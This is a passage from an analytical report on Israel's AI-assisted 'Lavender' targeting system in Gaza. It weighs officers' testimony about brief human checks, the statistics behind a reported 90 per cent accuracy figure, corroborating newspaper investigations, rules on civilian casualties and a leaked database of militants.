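This could have happened because a commander broke the procedure, because the procedure allowed exceptions in wartime, or because the army decided that checking a sample by hand counted as examining the people on the list. The IDF says only that its "regulations in force" don't allow technology to identify targets in place of humans, and that it reviews and updates the procedure as needed. In April it said that its policy had not changed during the war, but that statement was about who counts as a lawful target. It has not said whether the same rules on examination applied, without exception, in late October 2023.

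### What commanders said before the war

The army's description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with what senior officers in Unit 8200 had said about their work a few years earlier. Y.S (2021), in *The Human-Machine Team*, proposed a "targets machine". Abraham later confirmed that the author was the unit's commander. A public hint had appeared two years before that confirmation, when Siman-Tov (2022), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, attributed to the commander a remark about machines and big data that begins with the same words as a sentence in the book.

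Y.S. was thinking mainly of a war with Hezbollah and of rocket launchers hidden among homes. He imagined an army with 80,000 targets ready before the fighting and 1,500 new ones every day after it began. He wrote that thousands of investigators would need years to prepare the 80,000 by hand, and that many of the targets would be out of date once the war started. He also expected the machine to reduce civilian harm by showing when a launcher was manned and when the army could hit it without hurting civilians.

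He wrote that the army collects data on the population, including phone contacts, pictures and social media connections, and organises it so that a machine can process it. Developers then choose features that may point to a target. His examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. They build the model using known targets, adjust it, and test it on data that was not used to build it. Usually, he wrote, a "70% or 80% match is good enough". The machine can then suggest new targets.

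Y.S proposes that percentage as a standard for deciding whether a model works, not as a reason to kill anyone. The book doesn't show that the army built Lavender to this design, but it does show that the head of the unit wanted software that makes predictions. He borrowed a definition of prediction as using the information you have to "generate information you don't have". The IDF now says that its tools don't generate new intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain. Both statements could be accurate, because a rating would be new information even if an analyst could in principle open every record behind it.

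The book is also more ambivalent about human approval than the army's later statements are. Y.S. listed the approval of targets among the "bottlenecks" that his human-machine team would clear, but he also wrote that machines don't understand context or ethics, and that people and machines should reach "mutual decisions".

His model for this partnership was the *havruta*, a pair of students who study Jewish texts together by arguing. He retells a Talmudic story about Rabbi Yohanan, whose study partner used to give him twenty-four reasons why he was wrong. After the partner died, a new one gave him twenty-four reasons why he was right, and the rabbi despaired because he no longer learned anything. B. describes himself as a stamp of approval, which sounds a lot like the new partner's role.

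Unit 8200 seems to have adopted at least the book's vocabulary. *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, by G., G. and L., published on the army's website, describes how the unit's Data Analytics Center is becoming an organisation that works in "human-machine teams".

In the 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, Colonel Yoav described a system that the unit was already using. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said his staff started with groups of people, worked out each group's "close circle" of personal connections and calculated relevant features. They then ranked the results, set thresholds and used feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm. Abraham's sources later said that Lavender also involved ranking people and choosing a cut-off.

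Reports of the lecture differ on whether the system searched only among known militants. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, the system started from a list of people whom the army had already incriminated and used it to find other dangerous people within seconds. Ynetnews wrote that the system had picked out the leaders of rocket units from a large pool of known militants. The second version is much less alarming, because everyone in the pool would already have been a known militant. The step of working out people's close circles fits the first version better.

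Yoav also insisted in the lecture that humans make the decisions. His evidence therefore supports the officers' account of what the software did and the army's account of who was in charge. The feedback he mentioned would have depended on officers looking at each case. RUSI found no indication that the army had any process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use, and an officer who checked only a target's sex could have reported only that the machine had marked a woman by mistake.

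Perhaps Lavender is only the database, and another program ranks the people in it. The army may have replaced the tool that Yoav described, or it may not regard ranking people by their resemblance to militants as "predicting" that they are militants. The last explanation seems the most likely because the army words its denials so carefully, but it has never said what happened to Yoav's system.

The scale had grown. Yoav said the new methods helped produce 200 targets during the ten days of fighting in May 2021, or about twenty a day for the whole army. B. said he alone approved dozens a day.

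## What a check of sex can and cannot catch

The usefulness of a sex check depends on how often Lavender marks the wrong person and who those people are. Both depend on how the system rates people. The army denies that Lavender predicts anything, so the evidence about its method comes from the officers, from what two senior figures in Unit 8200 said and wrote before the war, and from outside researchers who have combined these accounts.

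### From known militants to a rating

According to Abraham's sources, the developers gave Lavender information about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software identified characteristics these people shared and looked for the same characteristics in the rest of Gaza's population. Someone who had several of them received a high rating.

Nobody has published Lavender's list of features. The usual examples, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often, come from *The Human-Machine Team*, which never mentions Lavender by name. The book predicts that people will choose the features at first and that the software will find more by itself over time. If Lavender developed that way, an officer who wanted to know why it had marked someone might not have found a reason he could easily check.

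In a talk in May 2026, Rainer Rehak, a German computer scientist who has studied Lavender, listed the data Israel collects on people in Gaza: communications, social media, payments, movements, family relationships and even genetic samples. His list appears in a summary of the event by a privacy association, the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026). It is not known how much of this data Lavender uses.

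According to the officers, the rating expresses how likely a person is to be active in a military wing. Some later descriptions change its meaning. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that discusses military AI, describes a ranking by how likely people are to pose a threat. That is a different measure, because a member who does little may threaten nobody. In the summary of Rehak's talk, the ratings also help to separate junior from senior targets, but Abraham's sources don't describe this link. A foot soldier could have a very high rating because the evidence that he belonged to Hamas was strong.

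### Learning without a list of civilians

Spam filters usually learn from two sets of examples, emails that people have labelled as spam and emails they have labelled as genuine. An intelligence service looking for militants has a list of confirmed militants but no list of confirmed civilians, and the status of everyone else is unknown.

Positive-unlabelled learning is a set of techniques for this situation. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning to sort cases into two classes "from only positive and unlabeled data, without access to negative data". Human Rights Watch concluded that the tool in Colonel Yoav's 2023 lecture works this way. The organisation's explanation calls the unlabelled people "negative", which is slightly misleading because they include the undiscovered militants the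 tool is meant to find.

Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, apply the technique to Lavender in *Automating civilian harm* (2026). In their reconstruction, the system starts from a small number of confirmed militants and rates everyone else in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble those militants.

Resemblance to the people on a list is not the same as the probability of being a militant. The two are related like this:

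*chance that the army has already listed a person like this = chance that the person is a militant × chance that the army would have listed such a militant*

The training data show only how likely the army was to have identified a given person as a militant. To estimate the chance that someone is a militant, the developers also need to know or assume how likely the army was to have found that person if they were one. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability a propensity score. The simplest assumption is that it was the same for every militant.

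That was almost certainly untrue in Gaza, since B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Suppose 1,000 people have a commander's phone habits, another 1,000 have a foot soldier's, and half of each group are militants. If the army had already confirmed 200 militants in the first group but only 20 in the second, the software would, without a correction, rate the second group much lower, even though each group contains 500 militants. Officers who wanted to include the foot soldiers would have to lower the threshold, which would also add other people with middling ratings.

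Teisseyre and colleagues call this kind of biased sample "particularly challenging". In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020), Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the assumption of representative known cases "rarely holds in practice" because conditions change over time and people may try to deceive the system. They show that a model can still learn from very unrepresentative examples, but their method requires the negative class, here the civilians, to keep the same pattern of features.

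That condition probably did not hold during the war either. One of Abraham's sources said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. Hundreds of thousands of people also left their homes. If Lavender treated new phones and new addresses as suspicious, and kept updating its ratings after 7 October, ordinary civilians would have looked more like militants. The developers may have corrected for this, but no one has said so.

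The list of known militants used to train Lavender included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, according to a source who had worked with the team that trained it. He did not consider these employees militants, and said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to cover civil defence workers. He added that training the software on such people made mistakes more likely, even if one thought the ministry employees deserved to die. The software would learn how a rescue worker uses a phone and then look for other people who use theirs similarly.

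Parts of this account are much better documented than others. Yoav's slides, which Abraham obtained, show a system that learns from existing Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. The 1-to-100 scale and the loose training labels come from anonymous testimony about Lavender itself. The claim that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning is inferred from the lecture, and the examples of features are inferred from the book. Rehak and Woodcock worked largely from published investigations, including Abraham's, so their reconstruction shows that the officers' story makes technical sense but doesn't independently confirm it.

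### What the 90 per cent measured

Before the army gave its blanket approval, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that the system was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. This is the only reported accuracy figure for Lavender, and it comes from Abraham's sources, not from a published document.

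The figure is an estimate of precision, the share of people marked as militants who really are militants. It doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed.

If the sample contained 300 people, 270 of them would have been correct. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

*1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034*

so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 87 to 93 per cent. With 900 people it would be 88 to 92 per cent. A sample of several hundred is therefore large enough to show that Lavender was usually right by the reviewers' standard, and chance is not the main reason to doubt the result.

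The standard of affiliation with Hamas is a bigger worry, because Hamas governed Gaza and had police officers, ministry staff and civil servants as well as fighters. A clerk in a Hamas ministry is affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. Abraham's article switches between the two. He first reports 90 per cent accuracy on affiliation, then writes that the other 10 per cent "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". The second statement would follow from the first only if the reviewers had counted only fighters as affiliated.

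If the reviewers counted civilian employees as correct, the true precision was below 90 per cent. For example, if one in ten of the people they approved worked only for the civilian government, 81 per cent of the sample belonged to the military wing. The loose training labels make this a realistic possibility, because reviewers who shared the developers' idea of an operative would have accepted the marking of a civil defence worker as correct.

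It is also not known how the reviewers decided who was affiliated. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. They may also have known that Lavender had selected everyone they were reviewing, which could have made them more likely to agree with it. The testimony doesn't explain how the reviewers counted doubtful cases, which must have come up.

An average of 90 per cent is also a poor guide to whether any one person was correctly identified. The officer who said "you know that statistically it's fine" was applying the average to everyone, but someone rated just above the threshold is probably more likely to have been misidentified than someone rated 99. RUSI's analysis argues that other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, should corroborate any match unless the model's certainty is close to 100 per cent, and preferably even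 then.

### 37,000 people and a moving threshold

Lavender's list had about 37,000 people on it at its peak. If 10 per cent of them were marked wrongly, that would be about 3,700 people, though the interval for a sample of 300 would run from about 2,400 to 5,000.

Such a list can hold thousands of mistakes even if the system very rarely marks a civilian, because non-militants far outnumber militants. Gaza had 2.3 million residents, and the 37,000 people on the list were about 1.6 per cent of them. If a tenth of the list, or 3,700 people, were marked wrongly, the system would have made an error for only about one in every 600 non-militants.

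The calculation assumes that the 90 per cent figure applied to the list at its longest, which nobody has shown. The sample covered only people above one threshold at one time. Each time officers lowered the threshold, they added people who looked less like known militants. If the ratings worked at all, those people were more likely to have been listed by mistake than the people already on the list.

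Suppose that the reviewers drew their sample when the list held 20,000 people, and that officers later lowered the threshold until it held 37,000. If Lavender was right about 70 per cent of the 17,000 extra people, the longer list would contain 2,000 errors from the original group and 5,100 from the new one, for a precision of about 81 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the threshold could also have been higher at the peak than when the reviewers drew the sample, in which case precision might have improved.

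B. said the list also grew because the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly. The machine then began to bring up police officers and civil defence personnel "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs", he said. A broader definition is more troublesome than a lower threshold because an accuracy check can miss its effect. If the army counts police officers as operatives, a new check would score them as correct results.

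Rehak thinks the movable threshold raises the question of whether the system was mainly meant to find real dangers or to fill quotas. In *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), he goes much further and describes producing civilian harm as the actual goal of such systems. B.'s account of officers shouting for more targets supports the suspicion about quotas. It doesn't establish that civilian harm was the goal, since an army that wanted to kill as many militants as possible and cared too little about mistakes could have behaved the same way.

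### How many errors the check removes

The sex check can remove only women, so its value depends on what share of the wrongly marked people were women, which no source gives. The table is based on a list of 37,000 people, 3,700 of them wrongly marked, and on the assumption that an officer always recognises a woman and never removes a real militant.

| Assumed share of women among the errors | Women removed | Wrongly marked men left | Precision after the check |
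|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,700 | 90.0% |
| One in ten | 370 | 3,330 | 90.9% |
| One in four | 925 | 2,775 | 92.3% |
| One in two | 1,850 | 1,850 | 94.7% |

If a tenth of the people marked in error were women, the check would remove 370 people and leave 36,630 on the list, of whom 33,300 would be correctly marked. Precision would rise by less than one percentage point, though the check could save the lives of the 370 women and their families.

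Women and girls probably made up well under half of the people Lavender wrongly marked. They would probably have made up about half if the errors had been random picks from Gaza's population, but Lavender was designed to find people who resembled militants, and the officers' examples of errors are mostly men or people in largely male jobs. Even if half of those wrongly marked were female, at the reported error rate of 10 percent, about one in nineteen of the people left after a check of sex would be a wrongly marked man.

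It is also unknown whether the reviewers measured the 90 per cent before or after women were removed. Abraham writes that they sampled targets "selected by the AI system", which sounds like the raw list. If somebody had already removed the women, the 90 per cent already reflects the sex check, so the first row of the table applies and the check would not improve on the reported figure.

The check could also have misled the officers who carried it out. With 370 women on a list of 37,000, an officer would hear a woman's voice in one case in a hundred. At sixty checks a day, he would catch a mistake about every other day and unknowingly pass about five wrongly marked men each day. To him, the machine would appear to be right 99 per cent of the time. Officers may already have trusted Lavender after the earlier, fuller checks, but the sex check alone would have strengthened that trust.

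### Which mistakes a voice reveals

Abraham's sources named several kinds of error. Listening to the voice is the only check in the right-hand column that the officers describe anyone making after the army had approved the lists.

| Reported error | Would hearing a voice reveal it? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An operative passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man | No | A recording of the operative to compare |
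| The new user of the phone is a woman | Yes | The voice alone |
| The person has the same name and nickname as an operative | No, if both are men | A date of birth or identity number |
| The person works for the police or civil defence | Only if she is a woman | Employment records |
| The person is a militant's relative | Only if she is a woman | What the two talk about |
| The person has left Hamas, or helps it informally | Only if she is a woman | Recent intelligence on what the person does |

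B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when an operative had passed his phone to someone else, and that this happened often. This is close to the worst case for a voice check, because the officer correctly hears a man who isn't the operative. An officer could catch the mistake by comparing the voice with an older recording of the operative, but the army may not have had recordings of junior operatives whom it had never followed.

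Even when a voice check reveals that someone else has the phone, it may lead to the wrong conclusion. If an operative gave his phone to his wife, an officer who heard her might decide that Lavender had marked a woman and delete the entry, which would remove a real militant from the list. Neither the officers nor the army has said how often this happened.

If a target had given his phone to a teenage son, an officer who could hear that the speaker wasn't a grown man would not necessarily have had a reason to stop. One source said that Lavender marked even some minors, and that operatives were usually over 17, "but that was not a condition".

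The phone errors also mean that the 90 per cent figure may have left out the most common mistake entirely. Abraham's sources describe two situations. In the first, Lavender marks a civilian because he uses a device that once belonged to an operative. The reviewers could have caught this error if they had looked into who he was. In the second, Lavender correctly marks an operative, but his brother now carries the phone the army is tracking. A reviewer who checked only the name on the list would have counted that case as a success, although the bomb would hit the brother's house. If many of B.'s cases were of the second kind, the share of strikes aimed at the wrong man could have been higher than 10 per cent, even with a perfectly accurate list.

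When Lavender wrongly marks a police officer or civil defence worker, it identifies the right man and the right phone but treats his job as membership of an armed group. Listening to him for longer might have revealed the mistake if he talked about his work. Even a full review might not have settled the cases of former members and informal helpers. One source called the boundary vague, asking whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, is an operative. A slower check would at least have required an officer to decide whether such a person counted as one.

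### The machine and the grieving soldier

B. may have been right to trust a statistical tool more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Grieving, exhausted people make mistakes, and some may want revenge. A machine that rates everyone by the same method could mark fewer innocent people than they would.

The army's sample can't settle the question because there is nothing to compare with the 90 per cent. No one has published an error rate for officers who identify junior operatives from the raw intelligence, either in peacetime or in the weeks after 7 October. A fair test would give the same names to Lavender and to a group of officers who couldn't see its ratings. It would also need a second group who saw the rating and then read the file, since that is roughly what the army says its analysts do.

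Somebody would then have to establish who was a militant, using evidence that neither Lavender nor the officers had seen, such as membership records the army captured later. The test would have to count the militants each method missed as well as the civilians it marked, because an officer can avoid marking any civilians by rejecting every name. Checks after each strike could have supplied some of this evidence, but the officers said the army stopped making them for junior operatives it had marked using AI.

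B.'s defence also casts doubt on the 90% accuracy figure it relies on. He said the system "has proven itself", but the proof was a manual review by intelligence staff about two weeks after the attack, when they were presumably grieving too. If grieving people were too unreliable to choose targets, it isn't obvious why their judgement was good enough to establish that figure.

A lower error rate can still produce more errors if the number of targets rises. Suppose officers working the old way had marked fifty people and been wrong about one in five. They would have made ten mistakes, while a list of 37,000 with half that error rate would contain 3,700. Ben Daniel similarly argues that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, they killed more people who were not the intended targets, because precision became a reason to use force more often.

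The answer to Ben Daniel depends on what the army would have done without Lavender. If it would have bombed just as many homes on worse information, better software saved lives. B.'s testimony suggests that the army would have bombed fewer homes, at least those of junior operatives. He said the army didn't know who they were before it had the system, and that his unit finished its targets very quickly.

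## What other newsrooms, other insiders and leaked records show

Reporters at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Israeli daily Haaretz have since interviewed other people who worked on Israeli targeting in Gaza. None of these newspapers has published a second officer's account of a twenty-second check, but their sources say checks shrank after 7 October 2023 and stopped entirely in some units. The New York Times also found a military order that closely matches what Abraham's officers said about acceptable civilian deaths.

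### Who the reporters spoke to

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) had the most sources. The New York Times team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. It also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their contents.

Three days later, on 29 December 2024, The Washington Post published *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024). The investigation used documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the army's AI systems, according to the text NZ Herald carried.

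Haaretz published Yaniv Kubovich's report on 12 October 2026. He spoke to four soldiers from intelligence and drone units, according to Arab 48's *سياسة النيران الإسرائيلية في حرب غزة* (2026), which describes the report at length in Arabic. Kubovich calls the soldiers A, B, C and D, but if one of them has the same letter as a source of Abraham's, that doesn't show they are the same person.

Most of these people are anonymous, so some of Abraham's six officers may also have spoken to the other newspapers. That could explain a claim made by one person or three, but not one made by eight or seventeen. Another possible source of overlap is Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies. It gave the Post a figure for civilian deaths and helped the German magazine Der Spiegel reach some of the ten Israelis whose accounts appear in UA.News' *Der Spiegel publishes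 military accounts of the war in Gaza*.

### A second figure for the review

The Post published the only other figure for how long a review took. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what the newspaper calls the target factory. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, which could take from three minutes to five hours.

The shortest review time in the Post's range, three minutes, is nine times as long as the 20 seconds B. said he spent. But the range covers buildings as well as people, and the Post doesn't say which source gave it or how often a review took close to three minutes.

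It may also leave out the cases that B. described. Another person told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought it acceptable that the army had halved the intelligence work at the start of the war, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work". If so, three minutes could be the shortest time for a real review, and checking a target's sex would take less because it involved no review of the intelligence.

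This is the closest thing to outside confirmation of the sex check, but it comes from one person, who could be one of Abraham's six sources. It supports B.'s account of what he checked, but not his account of how long he took.

Kingsley does not say how long reviews took. He reports that officers could spend more than an hour tracing the phones of a building's other residents, but they did this to estimate civilian harm, after they had decided that the target was a militant.

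An insider had earlier told the news site Middle East Eye that reviewing every target was "not feasible at all". That depends on what counts as a review. If a third of the 300 soldiers the Post reported had been on duty at any one time, doing nothing but checking the 37,000 people on Lavender's list, they would have finished in under nineteen hours at three minutes per person. Five hours per person would have taken seventy-seven days. The soldiers had plenty of other work, but the army could have found three minutes for each person.

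### Checks that differed between units

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, three people told the Post. Five people said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. A prediction from Lavender needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support it. Two people said the army cut this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that in the Gaza division, soldiers poorly trained in the technology sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

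At least eight officers told the New York Times that verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. At least two of the eight cannot be among Abraham's sources, but the three who described the looser practice could all be.

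Some units had more time than others to find targets, which makes it easier to believe both B. and an analyst who says he examined every file. According to officials Kingsley interviewed, several elite units had extra time to find a small number of senior figures. Most intelligence units, particularly those attached to infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to locate tens of thousands of low-ranking militants. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, which sounds like the pressure B. described.

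The Times also reports that when a phone seemed to be near its owner's home address, software flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to find out whether they had located the wanted militant. The recordings B. used for the voice check may have been calls like these.

The two American newspapers describe Lavender differently. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that Lavender is one of the databases that hold the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants, which is close to the army's description. Three people told the Post that Lavender scores each person on how likely he is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that appearing in Hamas files could raise the score, and that Lavender uses the features *The Human-Machine Team* had only proposed, such as often changing phones.

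Both descriptions may be right, since a database can hold a score beside each name. The Post itself refers to images of Hamas members "in the Lavender database". But its three sources contradict the army's claim that it uses no system to predict who is a militant.

The IDF told the Times that officers always verified the automated systems' output. It denied that a listing in Lavender was enough under its policy, and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

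That safeguard works only if the superior can tell what the analyst relied on. A former senior military official told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. An analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, but another former official said that in the reports "everything was treated as the same". An analyst's immediate superior may have known more than these reports showed. The army hasn't said how often a superior overruled anyone.

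### Reservists who were new to intelligence

The Haaretz soldiers help explain why intelligence staff knew so little about junior operatives. About a year before the war, military intelligence recommended that its staff stop following anyone in Hamas below the rank of brigade commander. Senior officers thought the new border barrier had made a large ground attack unlikely. A, who was responsible for Hamas targets in Gaza, said that staff "started almost from scratch" in October 2023, as translated in Anews' *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (2026).

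Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* quotes A describing the reinforcements who then arrived as reservists "who'd never even served in intelligence". A said they sat in the Targeting Directorate and looked for the least important people they could find. Anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or called himself Hamas became a target, A said. Some were Hamas members and some were fighters, but A considered them "small fry".

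The army's written procedure requires a trained and authorised analyst to identify each target, so A's account conflicts with it if the reservists were identifying targets themselves. But they may only have proposed names for someone else to examine. A doesn't say who approved the names or how many of them led to strikes.

The people in A's account were searching Facebook themselves, and A doesn't mention Lavender. A reservist could have spent an hour reading a man's posts and still have mistaken a supporter for a fighter, because the weakness was in what counted as evidence.

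Haaretz's sources said standards also fell in the drone units. They described three levels of permission to fire. The narrowest allowed attacks only on immediate threats to troops, and the widest allowed attacks on anyone considered linked to Hamas now or in the past. B, who served in a drone unit throughout the war, said the widest level was the default from the start. Under that rule, a former member could have been a target even if an officer had studied his file and knew he had left.

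### Fifteen to twenty civilians

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, the Times found. The order covered even the lowest-ranking fighters and allowed the army to attack them at home among their relatives and neighbours. Officers later needed their superiors' permission for more of these strikes.

| Period | Civilians a mid-ranking officer could put at risk, according to Kingsley |
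|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 |
| From 5 November 2023 | Up to 10 for a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to troops |
| By late January 2024 | Up to 10 in most strikes, with special permission needed above that for nearly everyone except the most senior commanders |

The army sorts strikes into numbered levels of risk to civilians. Level One allows up to five deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to twenty. Haaretz's sources gave the same three limits and added a fourth level of up to forty. B said his drone unit worked at Level Three by default, so an attack that might harm twenty civilians needed no approval from a senior official outside the strike room. Breaking the Silence, citing numerous testimonies, told the Post that the army accepted about fifteen civilian deaths for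 one low-ranking member of Hamas.

These limits governed who could approve a strike. An officer was still supposed to weigh the target's value against the harm, so a strike expected to kill twenty people was not automatically lawful. Four officers told the Times that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, occasionally went above the limit and approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians.

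A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US military academy at West Point, told the Times that officers might have mistaken it for a quota. The army removed the limit two days later.

In a 700-word reply to the Times, the IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It defended its methods as lawful and pointed to the scale of Hamas's attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. The army's defenders also see its estimates of civilian deaths as a form of restraint. Zehavi, in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage*, describes them as part of a careful effort to prevent civilian casualties. Estimates can serve that purpose, but how well they do depends on how accurate they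 are and how many deaths the army is prepared to accept.

Outside records show the effect of the new rules. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites a count by Airwars, a London-based monitor, of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times the number the group had documented in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

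### Why the order makes B. more credible

Abraham published the figures of 15 and 20 almost nine months before the Times reported the order. The army had kept the order secret, so someone inventing his testimony would have been unlikely to come so close. This supports B.'s credibility in particular, because he gave the figure of 15 as well as the one of twenty seconds.

Interviews by the Times also corroborate other details in the April 2024 testimony. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that the army estimated how many people were in a building from how many had left the surrounding area. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. Eleven said the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

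This evidence doesn't confirm that approvals took twenty seconds. Many officers knew the order, so reporters could check one account against another, but B. could have told the truth about it and still misjudged how long he spent on each approval. An army that became less careful about bystanders may also have become less careful about identifying targets, but it could have relaxed only the rule on bystanders.

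B. was only roughly right about the limit on civilian deaths. He said it was fifteen in the first week, but the order allowed twenty, and fifteen isn't one of the army's levels. His unit may have used a lower limit, or he may have remembered what usually happened instead of the rule. It would be reasonable to treat his figure of twenty seconds as approximate too.

Insiders can also be confidently wrong. In November 2023 a source told +972 Magazine that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", but the Times found that officers divided Gaza into 620 sectors and routinely used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one.

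A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how inaccurate this method could be. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, and the neighbourhood was largely empty by the time of the strike, so the method would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people. Two brothers who survived said 52 people were inside, and they counted at least 42 dead. The army told the Times it was trying to destroy a tunnel.

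Abraham's sources disagreed about how long the heavy bombing lasted. The Times also reported that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined. This fits heavy bombing that continued well beyond the one or two weeks that E. remembered. However, the total covers every kind of target, so E. could still be right about the homes of junior operatives.

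### The army's database of militants

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified database that Israeli military intelligence uses to track militants and their deaths. It lists 47,653 Palestinians whom the army considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Of these, 34,973 are listed under Hamas and 12,702 under Islamic Jihad, with a few listed under both.

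Intelligence sources said the names come from the groups' internal documents, which the army had acquired. The three newsrooms could not verify those documents. The sources also said the army regards the database as the only authoritative count of militants killed.

Common Dreams reported that by May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants. The journalists concluded that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The army confirmed to +972 and Local Call that the database exists, but told the Guardian that the figures in its article were incorrect, without saying which ones.

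The 83 per cent figure counts everyone killed as a civilian except 8,900 militants. If those militants were 17 per cent of the dead, the total was about 52,000. That total comes from Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters. The IDF told the Post that Hamas controls the ministry and that its data are full of inconsistencies. Common Dreams replies that Israeli officials and peer-reviewed studies have either accepted the ministry's figures or called them too low.

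A stronger objection is that the army may have killed fighters it never identified, including recent recruits and members of smaller groups. The subtraction counts any such fighters as civilians. If the true number of dead militants were twice the army's figure, the civilian share would fall to about two-thirds.

One critic, Aizenberg55 (2026), argues on social media that Hamas's own death notices show that over 100 Israeli strikes on homes were aimed at fighters. His example is a strike on the Agha family home on 14 October 2023. Early reports listed only civilian deaths, but it later emerged that Khamis al-Agha was in Hamas. This is a good reason to be careful with early casualty reports, but it does less to undermine the 83 per cent figure. The database may already include him, and identifying one fighter in a house doesn't make his relatives fighters.

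The army's count can also be too high. In October 2023, the army announced that it had killed Ali Qadi, a company commander in Hamas's elite force. Haaretz's source A said that Qadi was the only person in the house who survived, and that the army killed him later.

The list could be more useful for testing Lavender than for measuring civilian deaths. The army could check how many of the 37,000 people Lavender marked are among the 47,653 names. Some people would have joined or left an armed group between the two lists, and captured records can be incomplete, but the check would still test Lavender against evidence that was probably not available in October 2023. Neither the army nor a newsroom has published such a comparison.

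### Death counts and the time spent on a file

A high civilian share of deaths does not by itself confirm B.'s account. Careless checks would kill more civilians, but most of the civilians who died in strikes on homes could have been relatives and neighbours, who can be killed whether or not the officer has identified the right man.

Suppose that every strike kills the man it was aimed at and five civilians near him. The civilian share of the dead is then

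*(5 + share of targets wrongly identified) ÷ 6*

If officers identify every target correctly, 83.3 per cent of the dead are civilians. If they misidentify one target in ten, the share is 85 per cent, and even if they misidentify half, it rises to only about 92 per cent. A small change in the number of bystanders would affect the share more than the difference between perfect identification and Lavender's reported accuracy.

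The accuracy of the identifications wouldn't show how long the reviews took either, because an officer makes no mistakes by approving a correct list at twenty seconds per name and may make many after spending five hours on bad intelligence.

The bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 shows that a long review can precede a very high death toll. The target was Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander. Haaretz's D said that planners knew he was in a tunnel beneath several large buildings but couldn't tell which one, so they chose to bring down all the buildings above it without evacuating the residents. A said that intelligence staff expected 250 to 300 people to be harmed and that the decision went to the chief of staff.

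The IDF disputes that estimate. It told Haaretz that it had sent the plan back several times to reduce the expected harm, which it said never reached the hundreds. It also said that tunnels it hadn't known about caused more buildings to collapse. Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed, 69 of them children, and A put the toll at around 250. By both A's account and the army's, this strike received far more than twenty seconds of attention.

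## The 2026 film and the dispute over anonymous witnesses

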